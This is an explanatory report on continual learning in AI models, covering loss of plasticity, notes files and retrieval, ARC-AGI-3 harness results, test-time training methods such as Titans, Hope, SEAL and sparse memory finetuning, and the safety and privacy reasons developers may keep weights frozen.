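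Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that sustained learning needs a source of randomness. Networks trained with L2 regularization, which only penalizes large weights, kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks with no added randomness. L2 regularization did worse on the walking robots, where a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also stopped them from finding better ways to walk.

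Continual backpropagation also does nothing to prevent forgetting. It scores each unit using current data, so a unit that matters only for an old skill gets a low score, and the algorithm may reset it.

### Language models that train for too long

A study this systematic was too expensive to run on large language models in 2024, but one of its authors has since tested smaller ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved and then discarded it.

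Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first rotation. A model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The researchers summarized the pattern in a formula:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual words, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A network with ten times as many weights lasts only 6.7 times as long before it declines. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the problem.

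Delaying the decline for long enough may be all a developer needs. The formula predicts that decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and at about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. For a trillion weights it predicts roughly 540 trillion tokens, 36 times what Meta used to train Llama-3-8B, but this is only a rough guide because such a model would be 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. If the formula is even approximately right, the models most at risk are small ones with very long training, such as Llama-3-8B, which at 15 trillion tokens would already be past the point where decline begins.

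The measured effects were also small. The study compared each model with its own earlier performance rather than with a new network, so a declining model might still learn Vietnamese faster than one starting from random weights.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar decline in OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at this than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. Models with seven billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but Springer and colleagues explain the decline differently. They argue that after longer pretraining, a change of the same size to the weights does more damage to what the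 model already knows, so part of the decline is forgetting.

An easy precaution is to raise the weight decay during pretraining above its usual setting of 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to four billion weights with different settings and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, a setting of 1.0 gave the best results after ordinary amounts of pretraining, and 0.3 after much longer pretraining. Some models that looked worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning, so a developer who relies on pretraining loss may choose the wrong model. Stronger decay probably also makes the effect of early training examples fade faster, which may be a drawback.

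### Reinforcement learning after too much imitation

Developers often train a language model to imitate good answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When RL Fails after SFT* that too much imitation training can undermine the reinforcement learning. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes.

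| Preparation | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 |

After 32 passes of imitation training, the model was almost certain of every next word. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts, so a model that keeps producing the same answer has little to learn from. The repair moves every weight halfway back to its value before that training, then fully restores the small share of units most responsible for the overconfidence.

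With the repair, reinforcement learning adds 12.1 points instead of 4.9, but much of the difference is due to the lower starting score. The final result is only half a point better than stopping after two passes. The 32 passes are also deliberately extreme. The repair is most useful to someone who already has an overtrained model, and it works only if they still have the original.

Long runs of reinforcement learning can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the weights. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a model suddenly got worse at programming problems during an extended run. The researchers restored progress by replacing the older copy of the model used as a reference in training and clearing the running averages that control the size of each update. These fixes did not change the model's weights, so the model had not lost its ability to learn in Dohare and colleagues' sense.

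### Which remedies hold up

Remedies that work on one kind of network often fail on another. Liu and Mou (2026) compared several in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* L2 regularization preserved the ability to learn in a large image network but not in a small one, and it failed on language tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds random noise, worked on language but was unreliable on images. ReDo, which resets inactive units, helped somewhat on images and did poorly on language.

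ReDo is probably weak because many modern networks use units that never switch off completely, so inactivity is a poor guide to which ones have stopped learning. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports the same difficulty in newer reinforcement learning networks and argues for measuring how strongly training still changes each unit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found that the number of inactive units did not track the loss of plasticity in their language models. The model that lost the most plasticity showed no increase in inactive units after the fifth rotation.

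Resetting the whole network is usually too drastic. In *FIRE* (2026), a fully reset small language model did no better than the one that had lost plasticity, because the reset also erased everything the model had learned. A partial reset worked better. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a new network to copy the old one's behaviour, which keeps the skill and discards most of the old weights.

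Liu and Mou suggest making the tasks change gradually. When they abruptly gave images of digits new random labels for each task, a small network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the problem, because the real world rarely changes all at once. Abrupt change can't be the whole explanation, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

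### Do size and pretraining remove the problem?

Some recent results suggest that losing the ability to learn is a minor problem for pretrained models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained vision-language-action models on one robot task after another, using reinforcement learning and LoRA, and found that they continued to learn well. It argues that this is because each attempt provides so little information that even a small set of added weights can absorb it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on three tasks in a row and found only a limited loss.

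Making a network larger does not always help preserve its plasticity, or ability to learn new things. In reinforcement learning, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that networks with all their connections clearly lost plasticity as they grew, while equally large networks with many connections removed did not.

Short sequences of tasks are also weak evidence that a model will keep its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues' network benefited from its earlier training until it had learned 40 kinds of object, so an experiment that stopped there would have found no problem. Dohare and colleagues accept that losing this ability matters little when a developer fine-tunes a model only a few times. A model that learned something new every day would take about five and a half years to reach 2,000 updates. It might fare better than the ImageNet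 networks, because one working day usually resembles the next, but none of these studies has followed a large pretrained model for that long.

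## Learning from context, notes and retrieved records

Forgetting and loss of plasticity both come from changing a network's weights, so a frozen model has neither problem. It can still get better at a task if its context window contains useful information, such as examples from a user, records a program fetches from storage, or notes the model wrote in an earlier session.

### Examples in the context window

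Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, sometimes writes essays with a language model, one passage at a time. The model's first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it to the model. Its suggestions for the next paragraph can then be good. The weights have not changed, but the model's output depends on its whole input, which now includes an example of what Patel wants.

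Researchers call this in-context learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* dates the first demonstration in a large language model to OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020. It relies on attention, the part of the network that lets it use earlier text. As the network processes each token, it gives every token i in the input so far a relevance score, sᵢ, and converts the scores into shares:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

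It then mixes information from the tokens in these proportions. Suppose one relevant token scores 2 and two irrelevant ones score 0. The relevant token's share is exp(2) / [exp(2) + 2], or about 79%. With a thousand irrelevant tokens, its share falls to 0.7%, and it would need a score of about 8.2 to get back to 79%. Large models learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores and make many such calculations in parallel, so they can often find one sentence in a long document. But irrelevant text makes this harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance.

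Long inputs also require a lot of computation and memory. In the basic design, the network compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. Ten thousand tokens need 50 million comparisons and a million tokens need 500 billion, so 100 times as much text takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. Developers store intermediate results to avoid repeating this work, but those results take up memory. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about 330 gigabytes for a million tokens.

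According to Transformer, several companies offer context windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels. A job can produce more text than that. If an editor's corrections came to 20,000 tokens a day, they would total about 2.5 million tokens in six months.

### Retrieving stored records

A program can keep the records outside the model and fetch only what the current request needs. Researchers at Meta introduced this method, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020, and chatbots use a version of it when they search the web.

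In a common form, the program splits the documents into passages. A network converts each passage into a list of numbers, d, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the request, q, and the program calculates

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows in space that the lists describe. The program copies the passages with the highest similarity into the context window.

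A passage can closely match a request and still be wrong. Suppose an employee asks how much staff may spend on a hotel, and the request becomes the vector (0.8, 0.6). The section on hotel limits in the old travel policy also becomes (0.8, 0.6). The new policy replaces the hotel limit with a daily allowance and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 1 for the old policy and 0.96 for the new one, so a program that fetches only the best match gives the model the old policy. Fetching more passages or checking their dates would help, although fetching more passages also adds irrelevant text.

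Retrieval can also fail when nothing in the request resembles the relevant record. An agent asked to book dinner for a client may miss the client's shellfish allergy if it appears only in an old email about a Christmas party. A human assistant who had been at the party might remember the allergy without searching.

### A working day with a notes file

An agent might process invoices for a group of restaurants. Each morning, its software starts a session with an empty context window and loads a notes file the agent has written.

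The manager tells the agent to record deposits on fish crates separately from the price of the fish. The instruction stays in the context window, and the agent gets the next twenty invoices right. Later it tries to match deliveries to orders by order number, discovers that one supplier reuses old numbers, and starts matching them by date and weight instead.

By two o'clock the context window is nearly full, so the software replaces the conversation with a short summary, a step called compaction. The summary includes the new matching method but not the reason for it. An hour later the agent switches back to order numbers because they are quicker, and makes the same mistakes again. Patel says this happens with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which often reverses an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

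Before the session ends, the agent adds both rules to its notes, this time with the reason for the second.

| Information | Before compaction | After compaction | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about crate deposits | Whole conversation | In the summary | In the notes |
| Match by date and weight | With full reasoning | Rule only | In the notes |
| Why order numbers fail | Present | Lost, then rediscovered | In the notes |
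| Details of the twenty invoices | Present | Lost | Only in the accounts |
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An error in the notes can do more harm than an error in conversation, because the agent reads the notes again every morning. If the rule about deposits applies to one supplier but the agent writes "all suppliers", it will make the same mistake daily until somebody notices. Correct notes can also become outdated. If 2% become outdated each month and nobody updates them, about 22% will be wrong after a year, and they will look the same as the correct ones.

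### Does this count as learning?

Transformer uses the word "learning" only for changes to the weights. It compares a model that keeps notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

On that definition the invoice agent learned nothing, but the model and its notes file together acquired and kept some knowledge. They will handle tomorrow's crate deposits correctly, which is what the manager cares about. Hendrycks and colleagues test what the model itself retains, so a notes file could not have raised GPT-5's storage score above zero.

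Some researchers expect in-context methods to go much further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks continued scaling of current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that he considers it very plausible that better continual learning will come largely from building on in-context learning. Whether they are right depends partly on how much of a job a model can learn by reading about it.

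### Teaching the saxophone with written notes

Patel uses a thought experiment about a saxophone teacher to argue that reading instructions is not enough to learn a skill. The teacher sends a pupil away at her first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for a third pupil. Patel thinks no pupil would learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

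He is surely right about the saxophone. A player has to adjust her breath and lips to the sound she hears, and she improves with practice. The instructions can describe a good tone and common mistakes, but every pupil still starts with no practice.

Many office skills are easier to write down. Companies give new employees style guides, checklists and handover notes, which work because an accountant who joins a firm already knows accounting. She mostly lacks facts about the firm, such as which clients pay late. A fairer version of the thought experiment would pass the notes between professional saxophonists who had never played with a particular band. A note such as "The drummer slows down before the last chorus" would help them immediately. A language model has practised writing and programming extensively in training, so at those tasks it is more like the professional than the beginner.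 Patel partly concedes the point for software engineering, which he calls "very text-based".

His own work is a harder case. His human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things and thinking about what appeals to his audience. They could write down a rule such as "cut the small talk at the start", but probably not a rule for exactly how long a pause to leave after a joke.

Examples can sometimes teach a model things that are impossible to state as rules. Patel's co-writing sessions improve when he shows the model a paragraph he has rewritten, but he complains that the model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends. A program could save every paragraph he rewrites with the model's original, then load the most relevant pairs in the next session. This would preserve much more than a written summary of his taste. The model would still have to infer his taste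 from whichever examples fit in the context window, whereas an editor can draw on months of practice.

For physical skills, the best available comparison between learning from context and updating weights comes from Generalist's GEN-1.5. The model did surprisingly well with a single demonstration in its context window, but clearly better after a few updates to its weights. The updates also used much more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the weights.

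### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns from experience while its weights stay frozen. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid, with no instructions. The model has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. Everything it discovers about a game has to stay in its context window or in notes that the software puts back there.

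A model scores higher if it needs fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. People can solve every game, but most waste some moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

A program called a harness passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it determines what the model can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again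 every turn, with less and less of its history.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between companies fair.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on games outside the public set, at six levels of reasoning effort.

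| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights are the same in both harnesses, so the gap in scores comes from what each harness lets the model keep. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it needed very little new reasoning to play well. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

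These results support Patel's complaint that written notes leave out information the model later needs. They also suggest that better software can solve much of the problem without changing the weights. The set-up that scored 99.9% included the compaction he criticizes, but ARC Prize changed both features at once, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

The adapter score is a poor basis for comparing Astra with older models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

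Neither score measures retention. Astra's weights don't change during the games, so unless its notes are saved, it will have to learn the same games from scratch in its next session.

Within a game, however, Astra learns quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a model might need much more exploration to solve the same game. Astra's results are strong evidence that a frozen model can learn some unfamiliar things from very little experience.

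The games suit written notes unusually well because their rules are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Astra recorded the games in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position. A few lines like this can describe a game's state completely, but no such notation exists for a saxophone's tone or a client's mood.

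Agno, which sells software for building agents, ran a test similar to Patel's thought experiment on the public games. It gave a smaller model the notes of a stronger one, and the smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 at a third of the cost. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and Agno has a commercial interest in it. Notes from a solved game can also include the rules and even the winning moves, so a high score may show only that the smaller model can follow instructions. That would still be useful in an office where the same problems recur.

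### Later scores and the question of novelty

Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The table doesn't identify the harness used for each score and appears to mix harnesses, since its entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter score and its entry for GPT-5.6 matches the Standard one. So it can't show how much of the improvement since July came from the models rather than the harnesses. Either way, the top scores leave little room for improvement on this test.

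A high score is evidence of learning only if the games are new to the model. A model trained on many similar puzzles could recognize common rules instead of discovering them. Guanghan Ning looked for signs of this with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

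Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. A model could have trained on such puzzles and also have become better at reasoning in general. People who have played hundreds of puzzle games also start a new one with good guesses about its rules, and ARC Prize didn't choose its human testers for puzzle experience.

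## Models that change their weights while in use

A model can use a notes file to keep a fact for tomorrow's session, such as that a supplier reuses order numbers. Notes can't give the model practice, but changing its weights might. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compare the difference to remembering your first machine learning lecture. Years later, you have forgotten the lecturer's opening words but still use the intuition you gained. Similarly, knowledge in the weights takes up no space in the context window and doesn't have to be retrieved before the model can use it.

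In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that retrieval is the natural way to give a model new facts today, but doubt that it suits programming or reasoning, where the right record is hard to find.

Researchers have built several kinds of model that change their own weights while in use. In some, the changes last only until the end of a document. In others, they are permanent, which is closer to what people mean by continual learning but brings back the risk that the model will forget what it learned earlier.

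### A memory for surprises

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. Only the memory network's weights change in use. As Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, explain, the model turns each piece of input into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and trains the memory to output the value when given the key. The loss is the squared error, |M(k) − v|². If the memory already gives nearly the right value, the loss has a gentle slope and the weights hardly move. Surprising input produces a steep slope and a large change:

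S = η × previous S − θ × slope of the loss

new M = (1 − α) × old M + S

M is the memory's weights, and S is the change to them at this step. θ sets how much the new surprise counts. η sets how much of the previous change carries over, so that the memory also records what comes just after a surprise. For example, if a letter announces that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the next sentence may contain the date that matters.

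α sets how much of the old memory to erase. At a constant 0.01, half of the memory would fade every 69 tokens, so a model reading a million tokens needs α to be close to zero most of the time. The model sets all three numbers afresh for each token, using rules it learned in training.

The largest Titans model, with 760 million weights, averaged 52.5% on common-sense and language tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer of the same size. In a difficult test of finding one item hidden in 16,000 tokens, the best Titans version scored 95.2%, while three rival designs that also compress their input scored zero. Without erasing, the memory network's accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

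Other researchers have had trouble checking these results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) attributes this to the lack of published code and to several design choices that the original paper left unclear.

The tests also measured memory within a single text. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, calls the process "test time memorization" because the memory is normally cleared between texts. By this description, Titans is an alternative to a very long context window, and it would not retain information about a user until the next day unless somebody saved its memory.

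### Training on the text at hand

Tandon and colleagues keep training the language model on whatever it is reading, without adding a special memory network. This is a form of test-time training, which means training a model on the particular input it is given. Their model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, a program measures how badly the model predicted them and updates the weights with one ordinary training step, so a book of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates.

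The updates change only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. A second layer beside each of these never changes, which protects what the model learned in its original training.

Ordinary training produces weights that predict well as they are, but these may be a poor starting point for further learning. Tandon and colleagues therefore have the model update itself on each text during the original training. They measure its loss along the way and adjust the starting weights to reduce that loss. A toy network without attention barely benefited from updates during use when trained the ordinary way, but did almost as well as a network with full attention when trained with this method.

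The main experiment, from December 2025, used a model with three billion weights. On books of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next word slightly better than a standard transformer and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard transformer.

The 6% score at 128,000 tokens matches the share of the text that the 8,000-token attention window covers. At 64,000 tokens the window covers 12.5% of the text, and the model scored 13%. It apparently found the passkey only when it was within the attention window, so the weight updates contributed nothing to exact recall. Tandon and colleagues expected a weakness here, since compression discards details that seem irrelevant. Someone using such a model would still want to keep exact details, such as invoice numbers, in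 a file.

The rehearsal also slows training. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training was 3.4 times slower than for a standard transformer, and developers do most of their training on short texts.

Most forms of test-time training reset the model after each prediction. Tandon and colleagues point to an exception in robotics, where researchers kept training a manipulation policy on video of the robot's workstation. The policy improved much more without resets. This makes sense because a robot's next minute usually resembles its last.

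### Layers that learn at different speeds

A model that never resets has to keep some information longer than the rest. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose updating different layers at different speeds. They describe a standard transformer as having only the two extremes, since attention responds to every token while the other weights never change after training.

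Suppose one block of weights updates every 500 tokens, another every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. Over a document of 50,000 tokens, they update 100 times, ten times and once. Each update uses the errors from the text since that block's last update. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly. If it overwrites useful information, a slower block may still hold that information. The researchers argue that the fast block can then recover it, because training links the blocks' starting weights.

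Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also generates its own training targets. For most of the continual-learning tests, however, they took two existing Llama models, with three and eight billion weights, and made some of the layers updatable. They kept the models' ordinary attention and trained them on another 15 billion tokens.

In one test, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material supplied during use. A model relying only on its context window lost most of its gains when it learned one language after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory came close to the context-only model's score from learning each language separately. Hope also did better than elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of text, such as types of bank customer questions.

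Hope without full attention has the same weakness as Tandon and colleagues' model. In a test with several items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8%, compared with 61.4% for a standard transformer. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still supply neatly prepared data and design the rules for which parts to update and when. Liu said that several learning systems running at once are also hard to control, because it is difficult to tell which one made a mistake. He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

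The translation result suggests that Hope can do more than slightly reduce forgetting, but two languages is a very short sequence. Liu is clearly right about the data, because the researchers chose the languages, supplied the material and set the test. The model was not asked to identify Manchu as something it needed to learn. When asked whether his work was enough for continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, said it might be, "but I doubt that".

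The roboticist Chris Paxton called Hope "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". He was comparing models of up to 1.3 billion weights with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders estimate has a trillion. The Llama tests involved eight billion weights, which narrows the gap but is still less than 1% of that estimate.

### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, June 2025), reduces the need for people to prepare training data. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A program fine-tunes the model on the list with LoRA, which makes a lasting change to its weights, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The program repeats this with several lists per passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists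 like it.

The researchers tested a Qwen model with seven billion weights, either on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
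| Passage and the model's statements, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from adding varied restatements of its content. After practice at writing these restatements, a fairly small model produced slightly better training text for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 wrote for it.

SEAL does little to prevent forgetting. When the researchers gave the model one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. The practice is also slow, because testing each list takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 tests, which take roughly four to six hours if run one at a time.

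The method also depends on questions that someone else has written. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own, but a model that misunderstood a passage might well write questions that reward the misunderstanding. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, points out that in both projects the model chooses only the training data and some settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest, although in principle a model could write any program for changing itself.

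### Changing a few memory slots

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley tackled the forgetting directly by replacing one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight language model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model searches the table four times and reads the 32 best-matching slots each time. New facts can then go into a few slots while the rest of the model stays the same.

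Training every slot that the model reads would still cause serious forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. The researchers therefore score each slot by how specific it is to the new material:

score = share of reads × ln[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

The share of reads is the fraction of the model's reads on the new material that go to this slot. B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. Suppose a grammar slot gets 1% of the reads and is used in all 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1) = 0. A slot that gets only 0.1% of the reads but is used in nine batches scores 0.001 × ln(100.1), or about 0.0046, so the program trains the second slot instead.

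The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in a row, with at most 500 slots changing at each step. Afterwards, its score on a separate set of general questions dropped by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same amount of new knowledge learned. Some facts needed changes to very few slots. For example, the model learned that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna by changing only 25.

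This retention is much better than SEAL's, but the table has a limited size. If each fact took 500 slots of its own, a million slots would run out after 2,000 facts. Facts can share slots, so the true limit is probably higher, but a model that learned all day would eventually have to change slots it had used before.

The original method also requires a model built with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026) adds slots to already trained models, again with little forgetting. The best balance between learning and retention depended on the task. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only factual knowledge, for which retrieval already works well. They have not yet shown that changing a few slots can improve a model's programming ability.

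### Why developers may keep weights frozen anyway

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, a company might not want its models to learn from every conversation. If all users share one set of weights, what the model learns from one person can help everyone, but one person can also damage the model for everyone. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

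Shared weights also put privacy at risk. If a model learns the terms of a law firm's confidential settlement, it may reveal them to the firm's rival. Finding and reversing every change that a document made to a model's weights is much harder than deleting the document from a database.

Giving each user separate weights would contain both problems, but it would require more storage. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, while storing only a small changed part takes far less. In a 760-million-weight version of Tandon and colleagues' model, the updatable part has 88 million weights, or about 176 megabytes, and Transformer compares the size of a LoRA adapter to that of a short iPhone video. Storage is therefore not a decisive objection, although small additions may be unable to hold a large new skill. Separate weights also stop users from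 benefiting from each other's lessons, so a thousand accountants would each have to correct the same mistake.

Safety tests cover a model as it was when the developer tested it, so they may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning after release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point at Davos in early 2026. Students of machine learning hear that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin", she said, and a model that keeps learning does exactly that. It could pass every test on Monday and lose its caution about dangerous chemicals by Friday, without anyone intending it.

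Ordinary customers have a similar worry. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM Think, the company's own publication, that developers rely on static weights to build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today. He likes the idea of a model that learns with its user but warns that it could behave differently for different people, making it harder to keep secure and consistent.

A frozen model with a notes file also changes, since its behaviour depends on what is in the notes, and a test with an empty file doesn't cover every later version of the file. But a person can read the notes, find the harmful sentence and delete it, whereas nobody can yet read a weight update in the same way.

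### Updating in tested batches

A company can avoid many of these problems by updating the model in batches. It could collect users' corrections for a week, remove private or malicious material, and train a copy of the model on the rest, mixed with some old data. If the copy passed the safety tests, it would replace the current model, and the company would keep the old version in case something went wrong. This would mostly answer Choi's objection, because people would be using the same model that the company had tested.

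Safety testing works best when all users share one model. Testing a million personal versions for ten minutes each, every week, would keep about a thousand machines running continuously, and ten minutes is very little time for a safety test. A company could instead limit personal updates to a small set of added weights that it can switch off, but it would still have to check how those weights changed the model's behaviour.

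Updating weights in batches also causes delays. An agent that processes invoices can rely on its notes until the next update, and a week's delay would do little harm in most offices. A robot that keeps dropping a wet pan has to adjust its grip during the same shift, so it would need either a policy that can adapt without changing its weights or permission to change some of them immediately.

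## What a reusable skill is and why learned skills are hard to separate

Suppose a kitchen robot learns to grip a wet pan more firmly. Ideally this would help with every job that involves a wet pan, without changing how the robot holds an egg. That is easy to arrange if every job uses the same separate part of the system to pick up pans, but much harder if the ability is spread across billions of weights that the robot also uses for everything else.

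### The options framework

The standard definition of a skill in reinforcement learning comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call a skill an option and define it by three parts:

(I, π, β)

I is the set of situations in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β gives the probability of stopping in each situation. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option from those that may start in the new situation.

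The starting conditions also reduce how much the policy has to learn. A policy for docking with a battery charger, for example, only has to cover places from which the robot can see the charger. If the robot loses sight of the charger, β can be 1, so the option stops and the higher-level policy can select another option.

In the simplest version, β depends only on the current situation, so an option can't have a time limit, and a robot might pull at a locked door forever. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they started.

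A single movement counts as an option that always stops after one step, and an option can call other options. "Make a salad" can call "dice a cucumber", which can call "pick up the knife", and a planner can treat all three the same way. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than its original plan by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available, just as a cook stops dicing when a pot boils over.

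### How reuse differs from transfer

A robot that dices an unfamiliar vegetable shows transfer, but it may not have a separate dicing skill. A network can also solve a new task by combining things it learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalization. π0.7's success with the air fryer may be an example, although nobody can identify a part of π0.7 that opens drawers. Modular reuse requires a part that an engineer can start on purpose, test alone, replace and call from a new plan.

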